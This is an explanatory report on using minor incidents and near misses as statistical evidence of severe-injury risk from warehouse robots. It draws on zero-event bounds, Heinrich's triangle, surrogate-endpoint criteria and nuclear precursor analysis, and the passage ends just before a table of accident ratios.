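# Minor incidents as statistical precursors of severe robot harm

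## Why minor incidents are used to judge the risk of severe harm

Minor incidents are events that injure nobody or cause only slight injuries. Safety engineers have studied them since at least the 1930s, partly to prevent them and partly because they may provide evidence about deaths and maimings, which are too rare in most workplaces to yield useful statistics. This approach treats minor incidents as statistical precursors of severe harm and uses a long record of them in place of a record of severe accidents.

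This idea has a new use in robotics. Suppose a company has built a general-purpose warehouse robot and wants to show that it will very rarely injure anyone severely. The robot has severely injured nobody in testing, but a dangerous robot could also have a clean record if it had not run for long. The company has to work out how much it can infer from the clean record, and whether it can infer more from the minor incidents in its logs, such as bumps and dropped boxes.

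### A mobile arm and some basic terms

The warehouse robot in this example is a mobile arm, a single arm mounted on a wheeled base. It picks up boxes of up to 20 kilograms and carries them past people. It can bump into someone, drop its load, or topple if it brakes hard while holding a heavy box far out to one side.

A near miss is an event that hurt nobody but could have if its timing, position or speed had been slightly different, such as when the robot's arm drops a box where a worker stood a second before. The Texas Department of Insurance, following the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, counts an event as a near miss only if it also damaged no property, but this report counts it even if the box breaks. Minor incidents are near misses and injuries that need little or no treatment, such as a shin bruised by the robot's base. Severe harm is death or an injury that is life-threatening,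 permanent or serious enough for hospital admission, such as a leg crushed when a robot topples onto a worker.

A precursor is an event that would have led to a worse one if one more thing had failed. Suppose a mobile arm carrying a full load stops suddenly, two of its wheels leave the floor, and it drops back upright beside a worker. This is a precursor of severe harm because a slightly heavier box would have tipped the machine over. An empty gripper slowly brushing someone's sleeve is also a minor incident, but no single further failure would turn it into a crushed leg. Researchers disagree largely about whether most minor incidents resemble the lifted wheels or the brushed sleeve.

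### What a clean record can show

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an event to happen, measured in hours of operation, miles driven or tasks done. Suppose a robot causes severe injuries at a constant true rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability of no severe injury in T hours of exposure is then e^(−λT). A high rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is just under 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T. Drug-safety specialists call this zero-event limit the "rule of 3", and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

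The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, testing would have produced no events at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the robot is safe with 95% probability. Calculating the probability that it is safe also requires a prior, a judgement of how likely the various rates were before testing began.

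If the target for the mobile arm is one severe injury per 10 million hours, roughly what 5,000 full-time employees work in a year, then 3/T falls to that rate only after about 30 million hours without a severe injury. A thousand robots working day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours. One severe injury during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

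Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, a developer would have to run it for 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. To measure the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. By the same formula, measuring the mobile arm's rate of severe injury to within 20% would take about 96 severe injuries and, at the target rate, nearly a billion hours.

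Real robots are far from such figures. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, had logged more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation by 2026, according to GeekWire. Even if it had caused no severe injuries in that time, the upper limit on its severe injury rate would be about one per 22,000 hours, and the mobile arm's target requires about 460 times as much exposure. Research trials are much smaller. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety (2026)* reports 18 real-world runs without a collision by a robot with a safety shield, software that overrides risky movements. With the shield off, the robot collided in 27.8% of runs. The comparison is decent evidence that the shield works, but 18 runs without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate as high as about 15%.

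Exposure can also be counted in tasks instead of hours. Boston Dynamics counts the boxes moved by Stretch, its mobile arm for unloading trailers, and the total has reached 50 million, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). If there were no severe injuries over that many boxes, the limit would be about one per 17 million boxes. Comparing that figure with a target in hours requires knowing how many boxes the robot moves in an hour. Counting hours can also mislead, because total powered-on time often hides frequent operator interventions, according to *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* (O’Shei, 2026). An hour in which a person steered the mobile arm by remote control, or stood by and stopped it twice, is poor evidence of what the arm would have done alone.

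### Old hours and new software

The bound assumes that the robot stays the same, and modern robots differ most from a press or a conveyor belt in this respect. Many of their movements come from a learned policy, which is software trained on data, not written by hand, that turns what the robot senses and is told into movements. One example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, converts camera images and instructions into motion. It succeeded 96% of the time in a factory trial of 200 tasks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026). No one wrote a rule for how far such a robot swings a box when a person walks by, so there is no written rule to inspect. Zhao and colleagues noted that machine learning rules out most of the established methods of gaining assurance in a safety-critical system, which makes evidence from operation more important.

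That evidence also goes out of date when a learned policy is updated. The rate can be treated as constant only if the version is final and its operating conditions don't change, but Zhao and colleagues observed that developers typically update driverless cars during road testing. If the mobile arm's maker released a new policy every month and restarted the count of hours each time, it would need about 41,000 robots running continuously to collect 30 million hours before the next release.

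Starting from zero after an update seems too strict, since many updates presumably change little that matters, but it is hard to know which ones. Le Fil Robotique's *Anatomie d'un effondrement en boucle fermée* (2026) describes a case in which researchers compressed a policy called Octo-Base, keeping 86% of its parameters. The compressed version passed every offline check with scores almost identical to the original's. When controlling a simulated arm in a pick-and-place task, it succeeded in 0 of 72 attempts, against 40 of 72 for the original. These were task failures, not injuries, and compression is a more drastic change than a routine update. But the case shows that two versions of a policy can score almost the same offline and still behave quite differently once their own movements determine what they see next.

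Statisticians have looked for ways to give old evidence partial weight after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions with its software unchanged. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then uses the most pessimistic prior compatible with that and its other assumptions. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and the 90% confidence would be hard to defend for a retrained policy.

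Another answer is to justify only a short period of limited use at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness (2014)* uses aircraft as an example. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make hundreds of millions over its life. No regulator could demand proof of safety for the whole lifetime in advance, but the tests, together with confidence in the design, may be enough to justify six months of operation with a small fleet. Experience from those six months then supports another six months with a larger fleet. A robot maker could do the same, but a learned policy provides less initial confidence in the design, and each major update makes evidence from earlier stages less relevant. The evidence also accumulates only while people are already working beside the robot.

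### Counting minor incidents instead

When severe injuries are too rare to count, the developer can take the attractive shortcut of counting minor incidents and inferring the severe ones from them. The count is then a surrogate measure, a frequent and observable quantity used in place of a rare outcome.

The best-known basis for using minor incidents to judge the risk of severe harm is Heinrich's triangle. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, concluded in the 1930s that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. His original data are no longer available and researchers dispute the figures, but the Texas Department of Insurance still tells employers that about 300 near misses occur for every serious injury or fatality.

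If the figures held for the mobile arm, there would be 329 minor incidents for each severe one, and a target of one severe injury per 10 million hours would correspond to about one minor incident per 30,000 hours. To demonstrate that rate, the company would need about 91,000 hours without a minor incident. A hundred robots could accumulate those hours in under six weeks, whereas demonstrating the severe-injury target directly would take a thousand robots three and a half years.

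The robot would probably have many minor incidents, which makes their rate even easier to measure. *SafeStage (2026)*, a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, tested four learned policies and found that the robot completed its task but violated a safety requirement in 23.9% of all runs. Often it pulled an object out without first dealing with whatever rested on it, or left things in an unstable pile. Developers already use counts of small failures to decide whether a policy is ready. *ROBOGATE (2026)* proposes a gate that a policy passes only with zero collisions, drops in at most 3% of attempts, a grasp success rate of at least 92%, and acceptable figures for missed grasps and speed. None of these five criteria measures how badly a collision or a drop could hurt someone, so a pass is evidence about severe harm only if small failures are reliably linked to large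 ones.

Research on driverless cars suggests caution in using minor incidents to judge the risk of severe harm. Disengagements, when a human driver takes over, are frequent and easy to log, but Zhao and colleagues argued against basing safety decisions on their trend. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record how often a safety monitor failed but not whether it braked for nothing or failed to brake for a hazard. They found that totals without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

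### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite the triangle may have any of several things in mind. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, identified two basic tenets in the literature, one about the ratio of minor to severe events and one about their causes, and described a related dispute over whether cutting the former cuts the latter proportionally. For the purpose of showing that a robot is safe, it helps to split these into four claims:

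- Minor events outnumber severe ones.
- The severity ratio, meaning the number of minor incidents per severe event in a given record, is the same across settings and over time (the fixed-ratio claim).
- Minor and severe events arise from the same causes (the common-cause claim).
- Reducing minor events reduces severe ones in proportion (the proportional-reduction claim).

There is little doubt that minor events outnumber severe ones in most kinds of work, so collecting a useful count of them takes relatively little operating time. But this alone gives no estimate of severe risk, because it is equally true at ten to one and at a million to one. If the mobile arm has a minor incident every 100 hours, Heinrich's ratio of 329 to one would imply a severe injury about every 33,000 hours, some 300 times the target rate. The arm would meet the target only if its ratio were at least 100,000 to one,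 so a demonstration based on minor incidents has to establish that ratio.

The company cannot use its own clean record to estimate what fraction of minor incidents turn severe. Suppose its fleet has had N minor incidents and no severe ones in T hours. By the same reasoning as before, at most about 3 in N minor incidents turn severe. Multiplying this by the rate of minor incidents, N/T, cancels the N and bounds the rate of severe incidents at about 3/T. This is the same zero-event bound the company had before it counted minor incidents.

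The company therefore has to take the ratio from somewhere else, such as an older model, another company's fleet or human workers doing similar jobs, and argue that it carries over. So a safety demonstration needs the fixed-ratio claim, but in a weaker form than Heinrich's followers have sometimes used. The mobile arm's ratio only has to be no lower than the borrowed one for as long as the company relies on it, and doesn't have to hold universally.

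The main reason to expect minor incidents to track severe harm is the claim that they share causes. If the same perception errors cause both bruised shins and crushed legs, there is some reason to think the two will rise and fall together when the policy or the warehouse changes. But shared causes alone do not determine the ratio of minor to severe injuries. A mobile arm that fails to notice people will bump into them just as often if its base is heavier, but it will hurt them more.

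Halving a robot's minor incidents makes it about half as dangerous only if the change that reduced them leaves the ratio of minor incidents to severe harm the same. Developers are likely to be tempted to rely on this proportional-reduction claim when they compare a new version with the old one. But if the company wraps the base in foam, bruised shins will become much rarer, while the robot will be as likely to topple as before.

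## What must be true for minor incidents to measure severe risk

A total count of minor incidents combines hazards, such as bumps and topplings, that can respond differently to the same change. Whether the total can still track severe harm depends on how often each hazard produces incidents and how often those incidents turn severe.

### Severe harm as a sum over hazards

Suppose the mobile arm has several hazards, and hazard i produces incidents at a rate of rᵢ per hour. A fraction cᵢ of these incidents end in severe harm. This fraction is the hazard's conversion probability. The rate of severe harm, S, is then

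S = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + r₃c₃ + …

Let r be the total rate of incidents and wᵢ = rᵢ/r the share that comes from hazard i. These shares make up the hazard mix. Dividing both sides by r gives

S/r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

The right-hand side is the average chance that an incident turns severe. Nearly all incidents are minor, so the severity ratio is almost exactly 1 divided by this average. The ratio stays fixed if the hazard mix and the conversion probabilities stay constant. Otherwise, it stays fixed only if the changes cancel, or if every hazard has the same conversion probability, so that the mix makes no difference. Neither is likely for a machine whose hazards range from brushing someone's sleeve to falling on them.

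Suppose the mobile arm has only two hazards, light contacts and topplings, and an update makes it brake harder when a person is near. The harder braking halves light contacts but doubles topplings. The table uses invented figures, all per million hours.

| Hazard | Chance of severe harm per incident | Incidents before | Severe harm before | Incidents after | Severe harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
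| Light contacts | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.005 |
| Topplings | 1 in 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 1,010 | 0.51 | 520 | about 1.0 |

After the update, incidents fall by almost half while severe harm nearly doubles. Before the update, there were about 1,980 incidents for each severe injury. If the company applied that ratio to the new count, it would predict 0.26 severe injuries per million hours, about a quarter of the true figure, and would conclude that the update had made the robot safer. The total incident count is misleading because light contacts make up 99% of the incidents, while topplings cause 98% of the severe harm.

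The company would also notice the fall in incidents long before the rise in topplings. In 100,000 hours it would expect about 52 incidents instead of 101, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance, but only two topplings instead of one, which could easily be random variation.

The ratio can also change while the hazard mix stays the same. If the old version of the arm moved to a busier warehouse, where 1 toppling in 10 severely injured someone, it would still have 1,010 incidents per million hours, but severe injuries would rise from 0.51 to 1.01.

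Road data suggest that the ratio of minor to severe incidents can shift within a year. Lytx, a company that monitors commercial vehicle fleets, found that severe crashes per mile fell by 4% in 2025 while low-severity incidents rose by 16%, according to Carrier Management (2026). If both figures are per mile, the number of low-severity incidents per severe crash rose by about a fifth. Better detection of small bumps might explain part of the rise, but a prediction based on the old ratio would be off by just as much.

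### Why the conversion probability has to come from outside

The company cannot get the conversion probabilities from a record with no severe injuries, because the number of minor incidents cancels out and leaves the same 3/T limit that the hours alone give.

The circularity remains even without the approximation. If incidents occur at random at a rate r, and each independently turns severe with probability c, then the severe incidents and the ones that stay minor form two independent random streams, with rates rc and r(1 − c). Two robots could have the same rate of minor incidents and very different rates of severe ones. The company therefore learns nothing about severe incidents from counting minor ones unless it knows something about c from another source.

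Splitting the record by hazard doesn't avoid the problem. If the company bounds severe harm from light contacts at 3/T, does the same for topplings, and adds the two limits, it gets 6/T, which is worse than the 3/T limit for both together.

However, outside knowledge of how often an incident causes severe injury can greatly lower the upper limit on risk. Suppose the arm has run for 300,000 hours, toppled three times and severely injured nobody. With no severe injuries in those hours, the 95% upper limit on their rate is 10 per million hours. With three topplings, the 95% upper limit on the toppling rate is about 26 per million hours. If engineers have good reason to believe that at most 1 toppling in 20 severely injures someone, topplings cause at most about 1.3 severe injuries per million hours. That is about an eighth of the first limit, but it covers only injuries from toppling. If the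 true figure is 1 in 5, the correct limit is 5.2 per million hours.

Some of this knowledge comes from physics. On a level floor, a braking robot starts to tip when its deceleration exceeds g × d/h, where g is 9.8 m/s², d is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the axle it would tip over, and h is the height of its centre of mass. With d at 20 centimetres and h at 80, the robot starts to tip at about 2.5 m/s². If it holds a heavy box far out in front, reducing d to 10 centimetres without changing h, the robot starts to tip at about 1.2 m/s². An engineer can use this formula to work out which hard stops nearly toppled the robot, and the formula remains true after a software update.

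For collisions, injury models similarly estimate the chance of a given injury from the force or speed of an impact and the part of the body it hits. But a new learned policy may move the arm faster, so that more of its contacts cause severe injuries even though the injury model still holds. The company can reduce this problem by sorting contacts into classes by speed and moving mass. The conversion probability within each class then depends mostly on the human body and less on the software.

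Simulation can estimate probabilities too small to measure on real machines. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then weight the results to correct for the difference. A company could start from a logged bump, vary the person's position and the robot's speed, and estimate how often the bump would have been severe. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the company knows the real distribution of positions and speeds, and on whether the simulated policy behaves like the real one.

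Comparable machines are another source of data. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, proposed combining near-accident data with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In a hierarchical model, each machine has its own accident probability, but the probabilities come from a shared distribution, so data about one machine partly inform estimates for the others. The estimates still depend on a judgement that the machines are similar enough to share a distribution, and a robot running a new learned policy may be unlike any machine with a long record.

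### A test from clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict condition for calling such a measure a surrogate. A test for a difference between treatments in the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference in the true outcome.

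To make this checkable, Prentice required that the treatment have no further influence on the true outcome once the surrogate is taken into account. Let h be the rate of the true outcome at time t, M the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. The condition is

h(t | M, x) = h(t | M)

The surrogate must also carry some information about the true outcome, so h(t | M) must differ from h(t).

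For the mobile arm, the treatment is a software update, the surrogate is the record of minor incidents and the true outcome is severe harm. The condition requires that, for the same record of incidents, the old and new versions would severely injure people at the same rate. The total count in the worked example fails this condition, because the old version causes one severe injury per 1,980 incidents and the new version about one per 517. Separate counts of light contacts and topplings meet it, because the update left both conversion probabilities unchanged. Prentice similarly suggested that, in cancer trials where tumours recur in different parts of the body under different treatments, the surrogate could include a description of the recurrence as well as the fact that it happened.

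A measure that is a good surrogate for one comparison can be a bad one for another. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but was unlikely to serve for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Dropped boxes might be a reasonable surrogate when a company compares two versions of its gripping software, but useless when the company changes how fast the robot drives. So a robot maker cannot validate a surrogate once for every later update.

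The condition usually fails because a treatment affects the true outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A cancer drug might shrink tumours and still kill patients through its toxicity. Berger's *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* describes a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats in which the ability to correct the heartbeat was associated with higher mortality. Similarly, harder braking prevents bumps by the mobile arm but causes topplings.

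Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening also bears on which incidents to count. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that cancers outside it carried very little risk of death, but strict enough that women with an advanced diagnosis had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Similarly, a robot maker that counts only "serious" near misses must define "serious" broadly enough that other incidents almost never lead to severe harm, but strictly enough that serious ones are equally dangerous under the old and new software.

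Checking the condition empirically requires data on severe outcomes. The biostatistician Geert Molenberghs and a co-author restated Prentice's criteria as four requirements, one of which is that the treatment has a significant effect on the true outcome. A company with no severe injuries cannot test that requirement, so it has to argue from the robot's mechanics and software that no route to severe injury bypasses the surrogate.

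A surrogate that meets the condition can still mislead. Berger showed that the condition ensures the surrogate changes whenever a treatment changes the true outcome, but a treatment can also change the surrogate without changing the true outcome. Suppose an update removed 500 light contacts per million hours and added 0.1 topplings. By the conversion probabilities in the table, the update would prevent 0.005 severe injuries and cause another 0.005, so the incident record would look much better while the expected number of severe injuries stayed the same.

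### How the US nuclear regulator weighs each event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses minor events to measure severe risk without assuming a fixed ratio between the two. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how likely each event was to end in reactor core damage. The NRC set up the programme in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits it with pioneering the field.

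The process begins with reports that nuclear plants must file by law when a safety function fails or degrades, or when operations depart from the basis of their licence. The NRC has inspectors permanently on site, so a plant would struggle to omit an event. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory then screen the reports and discard about 85% of them. They keep events such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. An analyst examines the remaining events and can drop some after a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions.

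The analyst examines the others in detail, using a risk model of that particular plant. The model contains event trees, each of which starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, gives the remaining safeguards their estimated chances of failing, allows for repairs by the crew, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage.

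If the event included a disturbance, the result is the probability that it would have led to core damage. If the plant only discovered broken equipment, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage while that equipment was broken. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to review each precursor.

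A company could draw a similar tree for the mobile arm. Suppose the arm stops hard with a full load, lifts two wheels off the floor and drops back. Given ordinary variation in speed and load, it might have tipped over 1 time in 5, and a falling arm might severely injure a person in its path half the time. If a worker was standing there, the incident had a 1 in 10 chance of causing severe harm. If the aisle was empty but someone is there 1 time in 10, the chance was 1 in 100. For a slow brush from an empty gripper, the chance would be close to zero, but a simple tally would count it the same as the other incidents.

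The probability of core damage varies widely among the events the NRC has analysed. In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC put the probability of core damage at one in a thousand. In October 2024 a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open when operators tried to use it. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) put the increase in the probability of core damage at three in a million, over 300 times lower. Sattison's figures for 1985 have a similar spread. The programme listed 63 precursors that year, and the worst, a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, had a probability of about 1 in 100. The probabilities for the 23 least serious added up to less than 1 in 100,000.

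*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains that the rate of core damage can be estimated by adding up the probabilities of all observed precursors and dividing by the years of reactor operation. This is the sum over hazards again, except that each event has its own conversion probability. This method can reveal changes that a simple count would miss. According to Sattison, the programme found 169 precursors for 1969–1979 and 58 for 1980–1981, using the same selection criteria. The number per year had not fallen, but the estimated rate of core damage was about 14 times lower, down from 23 to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributed the drop to more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker links between failures.

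Davis-Besse is also an example of a true precursor. A relief valve stuck open there, and the same failure was part of the accident at Three Mile Island about a year and a half later. It confused the operators at both plants, but those at Davis-Besse halted the sequence in time. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) reports that management at Davis-Besse studied the event but did not share the information with other plants. The event was useful evidence because it revealed how a severe accident could develop, and engineers could have acted on it without knowing how many minor events occur per meltdown.

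### Where precursor analysis can go wrong

The probabilities depend heavily on the model. According to NRC (1983), an industry group reviewed the programme's first report in 1982 and concluded that it had overestimated the rate of core damage thirtyfold. The group had allowed for safety improvements made since the accidents, which was reasonable if the improvements worked. But it had also added operating time up to 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which would lower the estimated rate whether or not safety had improved. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's later reports, because the selection criteria and models changed so much.

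Risk models are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of the US precursors from 2000 to 2010, even though nuclear engineers had been building such models for decades. The gap is probably wider for new technology. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, note that the known causes of accidents in a new system can be a small fraction of all the causes. A general-purpose robot is such a system, and its event trees would also need branches such as "the policy detects the worker", with probabilities that might change at every update. Sattison advises, for nuclear plants, that a model may be inadequate if a noteworthy event does not fit anywhere in it, and this seems useful for robots too.

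Another error is to treat successive failures as independent. Suppose the mobile arm fails to detect a person in 1 approach out of 100, and its emergency brake fails in 1 test out of 100. If these failures are independent, both occur in 1 approach out of 10,000. But a wet floor might cause both, by creating reflections that confuse the detector and by making the wheels slide. If the brake fails in 1 out of 5 cases in which the detector has failed, both fail in 1 approach out of 500, which is 20 times as often.

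In *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (1995), Bier and Yi criticised earlier Bayesian methods for assuming that failures are independent, since one of the main benefits of studying precursors is learning how failures depend on each other. For example, a routine brake test shows how the brake works when everything else is normal, while a near miss in which the detector has failed shows how it works when something else is already wrong. Bier and Yi used a separate failure probability for each condition and treated the two as correlated, because the same components are involved. Good results in routine tests therefore lower the estimated failure probability in accident conditions, but only to a limited extent.

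*An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) developed this idea with copulas, which are functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one. An analyst can state what is known about the brake in normal conditions and in accident conditions, then choose how closely the two are related. The paper demonstrated the method on hypothetical data. For a new robot, the analyst would have to set the strength of that relation largely by judgement, at least until the company had collected many near misses.

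Adding up the probabilities can also count the same danger twice. An accident that needs both a hard stop and a person in the way can leave two kinds of precursor, hard stops with nobody there and people in the way with no hard stop. If the company scores both and adds them, it overstates the risk. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the simple sum with three alternative estimators on US nuclear data from 1990 to 1993 to see how much this bias matters in practice. Nobody knew the true rate of core damage, so the comparison could show how far the estimators differed but not which was closest to the truth. For a company trying to show that its robot is safe, overstating the risk at least errs on the side of caution.

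### Why minor incidents are better at showing danger than safety

No term in the sum over hazards is negative, so a single large term is enough to show that a robot is too dangerous. Showing that it is safe requires an upper limit on the whole sum.

Suppose the mobile arm topples 10 times in a million hours without severely injuring anyone. The 95% lower limit on its toppling rate is about 5.4 per million hours. If 1 toppling in 20 causes severe harm, topplings alone cause at least 0.27 severe injuries per million hours, nearly three times the target of 0.1. The company can conclude this without knowing anything about light contacts, because other hazards can only add to the total. To dispute it, the company would have to show that fewer than about 1 in 54 topplings cause severe harm.

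A low count of minor incidents is much weaker evidence about severe risk than a high count, because some hazards produce hardly any minor incidents. Suppose the robot's arm occasionally pins a person against a rack, and this nearly always causes severe harm. If it happens once per million hours, this hazard alone puts the robot at ten times the target rate. Yet there is a 90% chance that it never happens in 100,000 hours, and the company's log would contain no near misses from it. A low count can also result from poor reporting. The National Academy of Engineering noted that some organisations are reluctant to keep written records of precursors, because evidence that they knew about a problem could increase their liability after an accident.

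People will treat frequent near misses as evidence of serious danger only if they accept that those incidents could have ended badly. The National Academy of Engineering called near misses "inherently ambiguous", since each one shows both that something went wrong and that no accident followed. NASA came to favour the reassuring interpretation for the foam that broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle in 65 of the 79 missions for which there were photographs, and engineers and managers increasingly regarded it as unlikely to threaten safety or as an acceptable risk. In 2003 foam pierced the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry. By the zero-event rule, even 65 missions with foam strikes and no loss would have been compatible with an almost 5% chance of losing the shuttle on each such mission.

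## Heinrich's triangle and the accident counts that test it

A robot maker with no severe injuries on record has to use a severity ratio from outside its own records, and Heinrich's is the most famous. How far the company can trust it depends on what Heinrich counted and whether accident counts elsewhere gave similar figures.

### Where 300, 29 and 1 came from

Heinrich was assistant superintendent of the engineering and inspection division at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he told a meeting of actuaries that insurers kept the wrong kind of statistics. If a worker removed the guard from a lathe against the rules and the gears injured him, insurers recorded the injury under metal-working machines, lathes and gears. This helped them set premiums, but an engineer visiting the factory could not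 use it to find out why people got hurt.

Heinrich introduced the triangle in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* to estimate how 330 accidents divide by severity (300:29:1). He concluded that minor injuries, as the largest group of injuries, hold "the most valuable clues to accident causes". Manuele compared the book's four editions in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) and found that Heinrich kept the three numbers but changed his description of the accidents they counted.

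| Edition | What the 330 accidents had in common | Stated source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1931 | The same cause | An "absorbing study" |
| Second, 1941 | Similar, and of the same kind | An "absorbing study" |
| Third, 1950 | The same kind and the same person | An "absorbing study" |
| Fourth, 1959 | The same kind and the same person | A study of over 5,000 cases |

Heinrich never explained the changes, and they affect what the ratio means. If the accidents only have to be of the same kind, they could be all the falls from ladders in a factory. If they also have to involve the same person, one worker would have to fall 330 times for each major injury. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs through a hole in the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratio, he would have a 10 in 11 chance of being uninjured.

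Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition after Heinrich's death, told Manuele that he and his co-author did not have the lost data and worked only from the earlier editions. By Manuele's account, Heinrich used 75,000 accident records (12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 cases from plant owners) for his other famous figure, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents. Later writers, however, often say that the triangle came from those records.

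Manuele doubts that the data for the triangle ever existed. If Heinrich had 5,000 cases in the ratio 300:29:1, over 4,500 of them would have been accidents without injury, and companies in the 1920s rarely kept files on those. This is a good reason for suspicion, though Heinrich could have collected the cases specially. Even perfect files on 5,000 accidents would have included only about 15 major injuries, a count compatible at 95% confidence with anything from one per 200 accidents to one per 600.

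### How minor a "major injury" could be

Heinrich called an injury major if someone reported it to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, and minor if it was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. He said most major injuries were not deaths, fractures or amputations, and some caused no lost working time, but elsewhere he called the top category "major or lost-time" cases. Manuele concludes that anything beyond first aid was major, because insurers in the 1920s usually paid for small medical treatments too.

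Heinrich would therefore have counted a cut that needed three stitches as a major injury, but it is much less serious than the crushed leg that the mobile arm's maker worries about. If 1 in 20 of Heinrich's major injuries were severe by the stricter standard, his figures would imply one severe injury per 6,600 accidents. The company would then overestimate its severe injuries twentyfold if it used the triangle without adjustment, though this error would be on the side of caution.

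People who cite the triangle often overlook how Heinrich defined its top category. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 injuries with days off work in the same year had confirmed Heinrich's ratio, but all 31 cases belong in that top category. A ConocoPhillips pyramid from 2003 shows one death above 30 lost-workday cases, 300 recordable injuries, 3,000 near misses and 300,000 risky behaviours. The last two figures are estimates.

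Heinrich's ratio also doesn't imply that the minor accidents come before the major one, although he encouraged that misreading by writing that an unsafe act occurs several hundred times before a serious injury results. If each accident independently has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, the chance of at least one major injury in the first 33 accidents is almost 10%, and the chance of none in 330 is 37%. A developer who has seen only a few dozen minor incidents can't assume that hundreds more will come before the first severe one.

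### Ratios from other workplaces

According to Germain and Clark (2007), Frank Bird, the safety director of Lukens Steel in Pennsylvania, led a study of 90,000 incidents at the company from 1959 to 1965 and found 100 minor injuries and 500 property-damage accidents for each disabling injury. Later, at the Insurance Company of North America, he analysed 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies, whose employees had worked more than 3 billion hours. This 1969 study found 10 minor injuries, 30 property-damage accidents and 600 near misses for each major injury, a ratio that many safety courses still teach. Between Bird's two studies, the number of minor injuries per serious one fell from 100 to 10.

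The figure of 600 near misses is less well supported than the others. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, reports that Bird obtained the ratio from incidents that people reported and discussed, some during 4,000 hours of confidential interviews. If the 1.75 million reports were all injuries and property damage, the ratio would imply about 26 million near misses at the same companies. Interviewers could have heard about only a tiny fraction of these in 4,000 hours, so Bird would have had to scale up from a sample.

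*Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) collects ratios from several other sources. Fletcher studied 50 plants owned by one multinational, and Tye used reports from 2,000 enterprises. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published figures for individual industries in 1994. The table gives the number of lesser events for each event in the top category.

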